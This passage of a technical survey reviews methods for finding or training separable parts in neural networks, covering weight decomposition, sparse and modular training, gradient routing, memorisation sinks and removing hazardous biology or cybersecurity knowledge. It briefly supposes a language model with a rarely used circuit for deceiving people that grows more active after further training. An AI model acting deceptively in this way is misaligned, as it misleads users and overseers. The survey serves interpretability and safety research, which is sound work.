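The choice of removals also affects how many parts a single prediction seems to need. After "The princess lost", the 67-million-parameter model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the smallest set of subcomponents that would still predict "her" with everything else off, and found a set of six. Four carry forward the information from the word "princess" that a princess is female, and the other two respond to the verb "lost". With only these six on, the probability of "her" rises to 0.895.

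But when the researchers searched for damaging masks among the remaining subcomponents, the probability fell below 0.0005. They then repeated the selection with that search included and got 150 subcomponents instead of six. This larger set wasn't fully robust either, since damaging masks lowered the probability to 0.443.

The six are enough to produce the answer, but they don't suppress other computations in the model that favour different words. The small circuit outperforms the whole model because, with everything else turned off, there is nothing to suppress. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that much of the research on circuits has the same problem. A small circuit that reproduces a behaviour is therefore weak evidence that the behaviour is independent of the rest of the model.

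In a second example, the prompt contains an open angle bracket, and the model gives the closing bracket a probability of 0.547. Removing one late subcomponent lowers this to 0.158, removing another lowers it to 0.243, and removing both lowers it to 0.046. In probabilities, the separate drops add up to 0.693, well above the joint drop of 0.501. In log-odds, the logarithm of the probability divided by its complement, the separate drops are 1.86 and 1.32 and the joint drop is 3.22, so the interaction is only about 0.03. On this second scale, which is closer to the model's own arithmetic, the two subcomponents are almost perfectly independent, at least on this prompt.

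### Parts that are always in use

VPD tells parts apart by when the model uses them, and it rewards rarely used parts. The mechanisms that matter most may be in use on many tokens, so VPD might miss them or break them up. For example, a model might rarely use a circuit for deceiving people while it learns from ordinary text, but use it often after further training.

The VPD paper replies that the method can find parts that are almost always in use. In one attention layer, the method captured general attention to the previous token with two subcomponents, one in the query matrix and one in the key matrix, and the model uses both on nearly every token. The paper concedes that the method would have trouble separating many circuits in the same layer if all of them were in use at every position of every text. If the circuits are sometimes idle at different times, separating them should lower the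 training loss, but the paper says it is unclear how well this works in practice for circuits that are both in use most of the time.

This answer seems right about single parts, but the concession is important. If the model always needs two mechanisms, their masks always stay at 1, so the method never tests one without the other and can't show whether they are independent. In the toy network with 50 always-active pieces, for example, any other 50 pieces with the same sum would have done equally well.

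Decomposing the language model from different random starting points also gives different pieces. In repeated runs by Bushnaq and colleagues, the best-matching directions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.5, where 1 would mean that they were identical. Some of this variation is harmless, since a mechanism that needs several rank-one pieces can be split into them in many ways, but the variation makes it harder to treat each piece as a part that the network really has.

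### Decomposing only what one task uses

Dividing a whole model takes a lot of computation, and removing a single skill doesn't require all the parts. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, July 2026) describes a version that takes less computation, called targeted decomposition. It finds subcomponents only for a chosen set of texts and leaves the rest of the model in the remainder.

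The method trains on two streams of text. On the target texts, a search can turn the catch-all down by any amount, so the subcomponents have to reproduce the output without it. On ordinary text, the catch-all stays fully on. The penalty on importance applies to both streams, which pushes any mechanism needed only for ordinary text into the catch-all.

Vigouroux and Sharkey applied this to CSS, the code that controls how web pages look, in the same four-layer model. They found 1,638 subcomponents, using about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition. A model made of only these subcomponents diverged from the original by about 0.6 on CSS and by at least 2 on every other language they tried. It therefore reproduced much of the original model's behavior on CSS but little of it on the other languages.

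But many of the 1,638 subcomponents also serve other kinds of text, so together they aren't a CSS module, and removing them all would harm the model's performance on that text too. Vigouroux and Sharkey had to pick out the few that are common in CSS and rare elsewhere. One of these is active on the spaces that indent CSS but not on the spaces that indent Python. Removing such subcomponents one at a time harmed performance on CSS but not on other languages. Li and Subramani found the same mixture of shared and specialised parts among neurons.

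The clearest separation came from a twelve-layer model that had memorised two lines of Python, which import the libraries numpy and pandas under their usual short names, "np" and "pd". The decomposition found 248 subcomponents, some for numpy only, some for pandas only and some for both. Removing those specific to one library erased that library's short name, while the divergence on other text stayed below 0.01. When Vigouroux and Sharkey left ordinary text out of the training, all the subcomponents had heavy side effects, though they still reproduced the two completions.

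They then swapped the output directions within two pairs of subcomponents, each with one subcomponent for numpy and one for pandas. The edited model completed numpy with "pd" and pandas with "np", and its predictions on most other text hardly changed. This is stronger evidence than removing subcomponents gives, because training never rewarded them for working after a swap. But two memorised abbreviations are close to the easiest possible case, and most knowledge in a language model is probably less compact.

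The number of parts also depends on the texts. In the four-layer model, the two lines of Python gave 77 subcomponents, whereas the full decomposition uses 1,708 on the same lines. With so few texts, subcomponents that always work together can merge into one, so the 77 describe what those lines need, not how many separate parts the model has.

Targeted decomposition may also miss backup mechanisms, which matter for self-repair. If two mechanisms can each do a job, the penalty on importance favours keeping one and moving the other into the catch-all. Vigouroux and Sharkey built a toy transformer with two attention layers that could each copy a number, and the decomposition missed many of the redundant parts. They saw no sign of this for numpy and pandas, but some evidence of it for CSS. Removing only the subcomponents the decomposition finds might therefore leave the skill intact.

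### Tuning one number to destroy German

A VPD researcher used the full decomposition of the four-layer model to see how little of the model had to change to destroy its ability to predict German text. The plan was to keep all the directions fixed and train only the strength of selected subcomponents, raising the loss on German while keeping predictions on English text the same.

The first attempt tuned the 16 subcomponents most closely related to German. It worked but often damaged French, Spanish and Italian as well, probably because most of the 16 responded to foreign languages in general, according to automatically generated labels. Only one label mentioned German alone. The researcher then tuned only that subcomponent, which is in the last layer, by adjusting a single number.

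Tuning the one number on about four tokens of German raised the loss on German to 10.8, the level of random guessing, while raising the loss on English by less than 0.1. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common method that adds small trainable matrices to the weights, needed 32 tokens to do the same. The comparison is a little unfair to LoRA, because the decomposition had already used a great deal of German text. The effects on other languages are more informative. Although the training wasn't set up to protect French or Spanish, tuning the one number barely affected either, while LoRA damaged both. Restricting LoRA to the same weight matrix didn't prevent the damage, so the direction of the change must matter as well as its location.

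The subcomponent isn't specific to German, because the model also got worse at Italian. The best solution made the subcomponent's strength negative rather than zero, so it pushed predictions the opposite way whenever it responded to German. This shows that one piece of the weights can control the model's German with few side effects, but not that the model's knowledge of German is stored there. The test for that is removing the piece, which is a much weaker intervention than reversing it.

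### Directions in the loss landscape

*Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, 2025) introduced a related method, local loss landscape decomposition (L3D), which looks for parts without removing anything. L3D looks for small changes to the weights that would affect the network's output on each input. If the network uses different parts for two inputs, different changes should affect its output on them.

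L3D takes an input, picks another input at random as a reference, and measures the divergence $D$ between the two outputs. It then computes the gradient of $D$ with respect to all the weights under study. The method learns a set of directions in the space of weights, such that a few of them can rebuild each gradient:

$$\nabla_W D\approx V^{\text{out}}\,\Lambda\,V^{\text{in}}\,\nabla_W D .$$

Here $V^{\text{in}}$ expresses the gradient in terms of the directions, $\Lambda$ keeps only the largest values (the top 10% across a batch), and $V^{\text{out}}$ turns these back into a change in the weights. Each direction is a candidate part. Unlike VPD's subcomponents, the directions don't have to add up to the original weights, and they can have a rank above one.

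In toy networks with known parts, L3D found directions in the weights that closely matched those parts. One network had to square five numbers, and L3D found a direction for each. Moving the weights along one direction mainly changed the corresponding square, although larger moves began to affect the others. When Chrisman and colleagues moved the weights along several directions at once, the outputs changed mostly independently. Few studies of separate parts include such a direct test of interaction, but the computations in these networks were separate by design.

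There is much less evidence from real models. Chrisman and colleagues divided one attention block of a small model trained on children's stories into 100 directions. Many were easy to interpret, such as one for completing "Thank" with "you", but the reconstruction error was 40%. They also point out that a gradient describes only the effect of small changes. As with attribution patching, a part can have a gradient near zero even if removing it would have a large effect.

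### Larger models and an outside test

The only language model that VPD has so far divided up completely is very small. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, tried VPD on single weight matrices in GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B, and compared it with their own method. To test whether the pieces had recognisable functions, they showed a language model four passages in which one piece was active and a fifth in which a different piece was active, and asked it to find the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

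They also tested whether the pieces allow precise edits. They took a feature that a separate sparse autoencoder had learned, removed the pieces that seemed to affect it most, and compared the change in that feature with the change in all the others. The table gives the ratio of these two changes relative to the ratio from removing random pieces, so 1 means no better than chance.

| Model | Odd one out, VPD | Odd one out, rival | Edit precision, VPD | Edit precision, rival |
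|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 37% | 68% | 0.9 | 3.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 20% | 62% | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 22% | 57% | 0.9 | 6.7 |

VPD does badly here, but the test may understate what it can do. Bushnaq and colleagues say that the weight on the importance loss is among the most sensitive settings and often needs tuning for each model, but Cao and colleagues used the same value for all three models. They also tried automatically adjusting how strongly training favours having few active pieces, and report that this didn't change their conclusions. Either way, the precise edits in small models don't yet carry over to larger ones.

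The rival method learns features of the activations and pieces of the weights together, and switches each piece on only when its own feature is active. It trains the pieces to reproduce the output of the matrix they belong to, rather than using a signal from the end of the model. It leaves out the random and adversarial removals, because adding random removals to a similar method generally made the results worse. Its pieces are therefore easier to interpret and edit, but the training does not require the model to preserve its output when any combination of unneeded pieces is removed. Pieces with recognisable functions may not be the same as pieces that pass the all-subsets criterion, and no method has yet produced both in a large model.

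## The view that independence has to be trained in

Most of the methods so far look for separate parts in a network that has finished training. If the parts aren't cleanly separate, better search methods won't help much, and researchers have to change the training instead. Ordinary training separates parts only as a side effect, so the separation may be missing where someone needs it. Researchers have tried limiting the connections inside a network, controlling which weights learn from which text, and switching parts off during training so that the rest learns to work without them.

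### Networks with few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing nearly all of the weights to be zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*). After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the number they kept, until the sparsest models had about one nonzero weight in a thousand. A neuron with so few connections can read from and write to only a few directions in the residual stream, which discourages the model from spreading one concept over many directions.

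To test whether this separated the model's functions, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. For each task they trained a mask that froze as many units as possible at their average activations while keeping the loss on the task at 0.15. They measured the size of the remaining circuit by counting the nonzero weights between its units. The sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models with a similar loss on code in general.

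These circuits are sufficient for the task by construction, at least when everything else is held at its average. Gao and colleagues also ablated the circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact, and performance on the task dropped severely. Neither result shows what happens to other tasks.

The quotation mark circuit suggests that other tasks could be affected. It has two neurons in the first MLP block, one that detects an opening quotation mark and one that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head in layer 10 uses the first neuron's signal to find the mark and copies the second's to the end of the string. The circuit uses nine connections, but its two neurons and two attention channels have 41. The other 32 connect them to parts of the model that this task doesn't use, so the circuit is small but not isolated. An ordinary model would have far too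 many such connections to check one by one.

A second circuit provides better evidence that these mechanisms work the same way inside the intact model. The model determines whether to close one square bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text and applying a threshold. Gao and colleagues realised that a long list should dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The full model made this mistake on longer lists, so no other part of it compensates for the circuit's weakness. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

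Training a model this way makes it much less capable. For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves both, but Gao and colleagues had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits understandable. They describe such models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and unlikely ever to match the best ordinary models.

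### Penalising connections between groups

Sparse training limits the number of connections but not where they go. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, instead divide the neurons on either side of a weight matrix into groups and discourage connections between different groups. Their clusterability score is the share of the squared weights that lies inside the groups:

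$$C=\frac{\sum_{i,j}W_{ij}^2\,\mathbb{1}[i\text{ and }j\text{ in the same group}]}{\sum_{i,j}W_{ij}^2}.$$

A random matrix scores about $1/k$ with $k$ equal groups. Two groups chosen by a clustering algorithm in an ordinary network for CIFAR-10 images scored only about 0.6, compared with 0.5 for chance. This agrees with the weak clusters that Filan, Hod and colleagues found in the weights of similar networks.

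Golechha and colleagues then trained networks to raise the score as well as to reduce the usual error $L_{\text{CE}}$:

$$L=L_{\text{CE}}-\lambda C .$$

The reported experiments set $\lambda$ to 40. They used arbitrary groups of equal size because choosing better groups at the start brought no lasting benefit.

A high score below 1 doesn't guarantee that the connections between groups are weak overall, because small weights contribute very little once squared. Suppose a matrix has two weights of 3 inside its groups and a hundred weights of 0.1 between them. The score is 18/19, or about 0.95, even though the weights between groups add up to 10 and those inside add up to only 6.

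A one-layer transformer reached complete clusterability in all its components while learning modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, perfectly. Golechha and colleagues also trained GPT-2 small further on Wikipedia text and measured how far they could cluster each MLP matrix before performance suffered. They could cluster the matrices leading into the neurons more than those leading out, except in the first layer. The attention heads can still carry information between clusters.

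It is less clear whether the groups perform different functions. Golechha and colleagues report smaller circuits, and groups that specialise in different classes of CIFAR-10 image. But *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes the same work as finding smaller circuits with no increase in specialisation. Golechha and colleagues also found that their language models often needed only one of the groups to perform well, so the other groups may have been separate but mostly unused.

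In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) tested the link between wiring and function in small networks built from modules, varying the number of connections between them. Separate wiring guaranteed separate functions only when the modules had hardly any connections between them. The modules also specialised only if features of the environment were themselves separable, and were more likely to do so when the network's resources were limited.

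### Sparsity in a network with five tasks

The last of these conditions may explain why a general penalty on connections can produce specialisation with no groups at all. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, trained a network with three hidden layers of 300 neurons to apply five rules to the same two binary numbers: $a+b$, $ab$, $a^2$, $b^2$ and $a(a+b)$. Each rule had its own outputs. To the usual error they added a penalty in proportion to

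$$l\sum_i |w_i|^\gamma,$$

where $l$ sets the strength of the penalty and $\gamma$ its form.

After training, they turned off the weights one at a time and recorded how much the outputs for each rule changed. For each rule, they kept at most a quarter of the weights in each matrix, choosing those with the largest effect on that rule, and deleted the rest. The remaining sub-network still performed its own rule well, but performed the other rules less well. They found the same pattern with logical rules, with images of digits as inputs, and in a very small transformer.

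Shi and colleagues also calculated a score that rises as the effects of the weights concentrate on single rules. In the deepest of the three hidden-layer matrices, the median score after 5,000 passes through the data was 0.277 without a penalty, 0.481 at $l=1$ and 0.883 at $l=5$. At $l=10$ it was 0.874, so the stronger penalty did not raise it further. The first layer remained much less specialised throughout.

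Csordás and colleagues found that sharing depends on where a function's inputs and outputs are, which would predict this difference between layers. The five rules take the same inputs, so they can share early processing, but they must produce separate results at the end. A language model uses one set of outputs for everything, so a sparsity penalty might separate functions less well in its last layers.

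The form of the penalty matters as much as its strength. The sub-networks were compact and worked well with $\gamma=0.5$ or $\gamma=1$, but kept many more weights and performed worse with $\gamma=2$. Reducing a weight from 0.1 to zero saves 0.1 units of penalty when $\gamma=1$ but only 0.01 when $\gamma=2$, so the squared penalty makes many weights small but few zero.

The comparison with unpenalised networks is not entirely fair, because a rule in such a network may need more than a quarter of the weights, and the cut-off alone would then make its sub-network fail. A recombination test gives better evidence of independence. Shi and colleagues connected the extracted sub-networks along new paths and rebuilt a composite calculation without retraining. The sub-networks evidently kept working when their surroundings changed, though the test covered only networks that do simple arithmetic.

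### Choosing where a subject is stored

None of these penalties determines which function ends up where, and a developer who wants to delete a model's knowledge of virology has to know where it is. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed deciding this in advance. Training normally sends an error signal backwards through the whole network. Gradient routing multiplies the signal at each connection by a number that depends on the training example:

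$$\frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial v}=\sum_{u}\alpha_{(v,u)}\,\frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial u}\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial v}.$$

Here $L$ is the loss, and the sum covers every unit $u$ that takes the output of unit $v$ as input. If all the multipliers $\alpha$ are 1, this is ordinary training, and a multiplier of 0 blocks learning along its path. The multipliers don't change the forward pass, in which the network computes its answer.

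In a first test, Cloud and colleagues trained a small network to compress images of handwritten digits into a code of 32 numbers and then reconstruct the images. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to the first half of the code and 5 to 9 to the second half, and penalised large values in the code. They then trained a second decoder on the second half alone. It could reconstruct the digits 5 to 9 but produced almost the same image for every digit from 0 to 4, so the second half contained very little information about those digits.

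For language models they used a procedure with three steps:

1. Add new neurons to some of the layers.
2. Train the whole model, but on chosen words reduce the learning rate of the original neurons in those layers to zero or slightly below it, so that the new neurons do most of the learning.
3. Delete the new neurons, then train briefly on ordinary text to repair the damage.

Routing a few words to one part of a network can also move related words there. When Cloud and colleagues routed the word "California" to a single dimension of the residual stream, that dimension also came to represent Oregon, Sacramento and Los Angeles, an effect they call absorption. Once a region starts to predict a subject, it reduces the error on related text too, which leaves less for the rest of the network to learn. Routing can therefore work even when much of the relevant text has no label. In a small model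 trained on children's stories, routing removed a topic more thoroughly than discarding the labelled stories did whenever some labels were missing. However, the model performed worse on other stories, and the drop grew with the amount of text routed.

The need for a repair step shows that the rest of the model was not independent of the new neurons. In a 0.7-billion-parameter model, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 virology-related words to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. The table shows how far the loss was above its original level after they deleted those neurons, and again after 32 steps of repair and some retraining on two biology texts.

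| Text | After deletion | After repair and retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | +1.687 | +0.182 |
| General educational text | +1.939 | +0.032 |

Deleting the new neurons without the repair hurt performance on general text more than on biology. The repair removed nearly all of the general damage, so the model's general ability can't have depended very deeply on those neurons, and biology stayed harder to recover. But the neurons stored virology selectively only after the model had learned to do without them. Part of the reason may be that ordinary text had also trained the new neurons, so they could learn general functions too.

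### Why the rest still depends on the part

In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) blocked that route and found that the problem remained. They trained a model with 344 million parameters on children's stories, 100 of which appeared 128 times each and 20,000 only once. In every MLP block, they reserved some neurons for memorising the repeated stories. Within these blocks, training on the repeated stories could update only the reserved neurons' weights, and training on the other stories could update only the remaining neurons' weights.

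This strict division failed in two ways. Even with every neuron in place, the model predicted new stories worse than an ordinary model did, because most of its neurons learned nothing from the repeated stories. Deleting the reserved neurons made its predictions even worse, and this extra damage increased as training went on. Parts that learned from different data had come to rely on each other, which Ghosal and colleagues call co-adaptation.

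The general neurons come to depend on the reserved neurons because every neuron contributes to the output in the forward pass, so they learn only from the error left after the reserved neurons have made their contribution. Suppose the right output on ordinary text is 10, and the reserved neurons happen to contribute 2. The general neurons will learn to produce 8 and then stop learning because the error is zero. Deleting the reserved neurons then lowers the output to 8, even though those neurons never learned from ordinary text. Blocking the error signal controls what each part learns from but doesn't stop it from adjusting to the other part's output.

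Ghosal and colleagues prove that this must happen in a simple case, a linear network with two layers. The network sees one example that only the reserved weights may learn, and then takes $N$ training steps on other examples with learning rate $\gamma$. Let $f_d$ be this network after deletion of the reserved weights and $\hat f$ a network that never saw the example. Then

$$\|f_d(x)-\hat f(x)\|\;\ge\; N\gamma(1-\gamma)^N c^2\,\|x\|,$$

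where $c$ is the smallest similarity between any two inputs, which the proof assumes to be positive. If all the inputs have something in common, deletion can't restore the network that would have existed without the memorised example.

The theorem's lower bound increases at first, but it peaks when $N$ is about $1/\gamma$ and then falls towards zero. The theorem therefore explains why the dependence arises, but it does not show that co-adaptation keeps increasing with more training, although the paper presents this as a prediction of the theorem. The evidence for continued growth comes from the experiment.

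### Training with the part switched off

If the general neurons adjust to what the reserved neurons contribute, the obvious remedy is to train the general neurons some of the time without that contribution. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) do this in *Beyond Data Filtering* with a method called selective gradient masking. They reserve one attention head and 64 MLP neurons in every layer for the subject they want to remove, and treat each text according to its label.

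| Text | Forward pass | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| On the subject to remove | Whole network | Reserved weights only |
| No label, or an uncertain one | Whole network | All weights |
| Definitely on other subjects | Reserved weights set to zero | All other weights |

The last row deals with co-adaptation. In the example above, the general neurons must now produce 10 on their own. If the reserved neurons still added 2, the output would be 12 whenever they were on, which would be an error on the unlabelled text that trains the whole network. The output can be 10 in both conditions only if the reserved neurons add nothing on ordinary text, and then deleting them does no harm.

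Shilov and colleagues also block learning at a different point from Cloud and colleagues, who blocked the error signal at the neurons' activations. That stops the signal from reaching earlier layers through those neurons, but the weights leading out of the neurons still learn. Shilov and colleagues' method, selective gradient masking, computes all the gradients normally and then discards those for the weights that shouldn't change.

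They tested the method on a model with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to remove. Of the other articles, 10% received the treatment in the last row, and the remaining 90% counted as unlabelled. After deletion, the loss on biology was higher than in a model trained without biology articles, and even higher than in one that also lacked articles on medicine, chemistry and environmental science. This is possible because articles on other subjects contain some biology, which the reserved weights absorb. The method also slightly raised the loss on general topics, by about as much as training with 5% or 6% less compute would.

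Shilov and colleagues measured how much knowledge leaks outside the reserved weights by removing Spanish from a bilingual model with 64 million parameters. They withheld the labels of 20% of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, a leakage of less than 1%. Smaller models leaked more. These figures may be too low, because any general damage from the deletion also raises the loss on Spanish, which makes leakage look smaller. There was some general damage, since the model's loss on English was about the same as that of a model 80% of the way through ordinary training on well-filtered text.

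### Several removable modules

Roland and colleagues extended this approach to several subjects at once. They call the ordinary MLP blocks the core, and add a small MLP module for each subject beside every block. On text about virology, for example, the core and the virology module both run. The module learns from all of these texts, and the core from only some. On ordinary text the modules are usually off, but sometimes one randomly chosen module is on, so that the core also learns to work alongside it.

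Each score is the share of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same loss. In a test with four removable categories of children's stories, the core scored 0.94 on general stories, and categories whose modules were on averaged 0.95. With its module removed, one category scored 0.61, compared with 0.65 for a model that had never trained on it. The score remains this high because most of the language in those stories also occurs in the others, and the module contains only what the category adds.

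Roland and colleagues then trained a model with 800 million parameters to store virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp in separate modules. The model performed equally well on virology with only the virology module on and with all four on, although it had never trained with all four on at once. This is one of the few direct tests of interaction between parts of a language model, and it suggests that these four modules barely interact. Low-rank adapters trained separately on a single frozen model generally interfered with each other when combined. In a series of models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, removing a module also gave results close to those of training on filtered text, although the two largest sizes had only one run each.

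The core works without the virology module, but the module has never run without the core and presumably can't do anything alone. An earlier method called DEMix made its modules fully independent by giving every subject its own expert with no shared core. Roland and colleagues found that it performed poorly when some subjects had little text, because each expert had to learn basic language again.

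Some knowledge may also be inseparable from the rest, whatever the method. Roland and colleagues concede that it may be impossible to separate a dangerous skill cleanly from a useful one when the two overlap heavily.

### Memorised text and general ability

Ghosal and colleagues found that how easily memorised text can be separated from the rest of a model depends on the text, even though one story contributes little to general ability compared with a subject such as virology. They trained two models normally, without reserved neurons. The repeated texts were ordinary stories for one model and stories with random strings of tokens (known as canaries) attached for the other. They then used a learned mask and a gradient method to look for the neurons responsible for the memorised text, and deleted the neurons they found.

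With both methods, targeting ordinary stories damaged the model's predictions on new stories more than targeting canaries did. The gradient method removed canaries very effectively but ordinary stories poorly. Earlier research on memorisation often used canaries, so it may have made memorised text look more separable than it is.

Ghosal and colleagues offer a proof of why training would mix the two, again for a linear network with two layers. From suitable starting weights, an idealised form of training finds the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. Let $W^*$ be the smallest solution that fits the ordinary examples, and $\Delta$ the correction that the memorised example needs. Storing the correction in a new direction of its own gives

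$$\|W_{\text{separate}}\|^2=\|W^*\|^2+\|\Delta\|^2 .$$

Spreading it over the $k$ directions that the network already uses, plus one new one, gives at most

$$\|W_{\text{shared}}\|^2\le\|W^*\|^2+\frac{2\|\Delta\|^2}{k}.$$

With a correction of size 2 and ten existing directions, the separate solution adds 4 to the sum and the shared one adds at most 0.8, so training can't end at the separate solution. Shi and colleagues found something similar with a penalty on squares, which also left each function spread over many small weights.

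The theorem is narrower than the informal claim that gradient descent tends to find entangled solutions. It assumes that a shared solution exists, that the correction is fairly large and that the existing weights are small. It proves only that training doesn't reach the completely separate solution, so it doesn't rule out partial separation.

### Memorisation sinks

In Ghosal and colleagues' own method, most neurons learn from every text. In the small model, 70% of the MLP neurons are shared and the other 30% form a pool of sinks. Each text has an identifying number that determines which 30% of the pool is active, so a repeated story activates the same sinks every time. There are far fewer sinks than stories, so each sink is active for many stories.

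The method relies on forgetting, not a rule, to keep memorised text out of the shared neurons. When a repeated story appears, both the shared neurons and the story's sinks learn some of its details. Other stories then partly overwrite those details in the shared neurons. The sinks keep more because most other stories leave any given sink switched off. When the story returns, the sinks already predict much of it, so the shared neurons learn little from the remaining error. After training, Ghosal and colleagues delete the whole pool of sinks.

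The switching also limits co-adaptation, because the shared neurons can't rely on a sink that is off for most texts. The protection is less complete than in selective gradient masking. Every text has some sinks on, so the model never trains with the whole pool off, and the shared neurons could still adjust to the pool's typical output. This doesn't seem to have mattered much, because after the deletion the model predicted new stories about as well as an ordinary model.

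Some memorisation remains after the sinks are deleted. The model's loss on the repeated stories was then about 66% of the loss of a model that had never memorised them, while an ordinary model's loss fell almost to zero.

Larger models gave similar results. Ghosal and colleagues trained a model with 360 million parameters on a billion tokens and one with 1.7 billion parameters on two billion. The data was mostly web text, but it also included 5,000 children's stories that appeared repeatedly. Repetition helps a model predict new stories, but it also leads the model to memorise the repeated ones. With the sinks deleted, both models predicted new stories at least about as well as models that had seen each story once. The gap in loss between new and memorised stories was at most half as large as after ordinary training. Up to half of the memorisation effect may therefore remain in the shared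 neurons, and Ghosal and colleagues didn't test whether someone could extract the stories from those neurons.

The method also requires a repeated text to be identified each time it appears. It still worked when up to 10% of the identifying numbers were wrong, but it isolated memorised text much less well when 50% were wrong. It failed when each text switched on 70% of the pool, probably because the sinks were then on too often to avoid being overwritten. The method harmed general performance more in smaller models.

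### Moving knowledge that is already there

These methods all require training a model from scratch, but developers may want to separate knowledge in a model they already have. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried this in mixture-of-experts models, which replace each MLP block with many smaller ones called experts. A router picks a few experts for each token.

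Jin and colleagues add eight experts to every layer. They find the existing experts that the model uses more for hazardous text than general text, copy them, and weaken the originals by multiplying their outputs or weights by a factor between 0.3 and 0.7. During further training, hazardous text can't change the original experts, and general text runs with the new experts switched off. Extra penalties train the router to send hazardous text to the new experts and general text elsewhere. They hope the hazardous knowledge in the original experts will fade because nothing reinforces it. Attention heads and the other shared weights stay frozen.

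The next table shows accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity, where guessing scores 25%. The fourth column is the share of the original model's above-chance accuracy that remained after removing the new experts. The last column shows the result after a further clean-up step, in which Jin and colleagues scramble the remaining model's internal response to hazardous text.

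| Model and subject | Original | New experts removed | Share left | After clean-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, biology | 83.2% | 62.9% | 65% | 32.4% |
| Intern-S2, biology | 83.4% | 64.3% | 67% | 29.6% |
| Gemma 4, biology | 78.9% | 70.2% | 84% | 33.6% |
| Qwen3.5, cybersecurity | 57.6% | 43.2% | 56% | 28.2% |
| Intern-S2, cybersecurity | 58.9% | 45.1% | 59% | 26.3% |
| Gemma 4, cybersecurity | 50.8% | 48.1% | 90% | 29.4% |

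Removing the new experts left more than half of the knowledge in place in every case. The new experts do matter, because removing the same number of randomly chosen original experts from Intern-S2 barely changed its biology score. Removing the new ones was also fairly selective, lowering general knowledge scores in the biology models by only one or two points. But the separation is far weaker than in models that learned the subject under similar rules from the start.

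Jin and colleagues emphasise a much larger drop of 48.4 points for biology in Qwen3.5. They measured it by comparing the cleaned model's accuracy with the new experts (80.8%) and without them (32.4%). They conclude that the experts store the knowledge.

The combined effect of the two interventions suggests instead that the new experts and the remaining weights are largely backups for each other. After relocation but before any removal, Qwen3.5 scored 81.8%. Removing the new experts lowered this by 18.9 points, the clean-up with the experts in place lowered it by 1.0, and doing both lowered it by 49.4. That is 29.5 points more than the sum of the two separate drops, and the same calculation gives 17.2 for Intern-S2 and 31.4 for Gemma 4. In four of the six experiments, including this one on Qwen3.5, the new experts' weights didn't change after Jin and colleagues copied them, so the method had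 duplicated much of the knowledge without clearing it from its original place.

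## Whether the answer depends on the unit examined

Two studies can examine similar networks and disagree about their modules because they divide the networks into different units. Saha and colleagues think this explains many reports that a network has no modules. Researchers usually check whether individual neurons respond to only one function. When they find that most respond to several, they conclude that the functions use the same parts of the network, even though the functions could occupy separate directions that each span many neurons. The methods that split weight matrices into pieces spanning several attention heads use a similar idea, but Saha's team divides a layer's activity rather than its weights.

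### Two neurons and two numbers

Suppose a network carries a number $a$ for task A and a number $b$ for task B, and stores them in two neurons as

$$n_1=a+b,\qquad n_2=a-b.$$

Later parts of the network recover $a$ as half the sum of the two activations and $b$ as half their difference. If $a=3$ and $b=1$, the activations are 4 and 2. The table shows what the later parts recover after different removals.

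| Set to zero | Recovered $a$ | Recovered $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 1 |
| Neuron 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Neuron 2 | 2 | 2 |
| The direction in which both neurons rise together | 0 | 1 |
| The direction in which neuron 1 rises and neuron 2 falls | 3 | 0 |

If two neurons store the numbers $a$ and $b$ as $n_1=a+b$ and $n_2=a-b$, removing either neuron ruins both numbers. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives the new coordinates $(n_1+n_2)/\sqrt2=\sqrt2\,a$ and $(n_1-n_2)/\sqrt2=\sqrt2\,b$. Removing one of these coordinates erases one number and leaves the other intact, so the two functions are completely separate even though neither neuron is specialised.

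A rotation can't always separate two numbers stored across a pair of neurons. If the activations are $n_1=a+b$ and $n_2=b$, changing $a$ moves the activity along the first neuron's axis, while changing $b$ moves it along a diagonal. These directions are 45 degrees apart, and a rotation can't make them perpendicular because it preserves angles. Subtracting the second activation from the first does separate the numbers, because $n_1-n_2=a$ and $n_2=b$. Replacing $n_1$ with $n_1-n_2$ is an invertible linear map, and such maps can stretch and shear the space as well as rotate it.

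A map that stretches activations also magnifies errors in them. If $n_2$ were only $0.01b$, the map would have to multiply the second activation by 100, and an error of 0.01 there would shift the recovered values of both numbers by 1. The condition number measures how uneven the stretching is, as the largest factor by which a map stretches any direction divided by the smallest. A rotation has a condition number of 1, and this map has one of about 200.

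### Three levels of modularity

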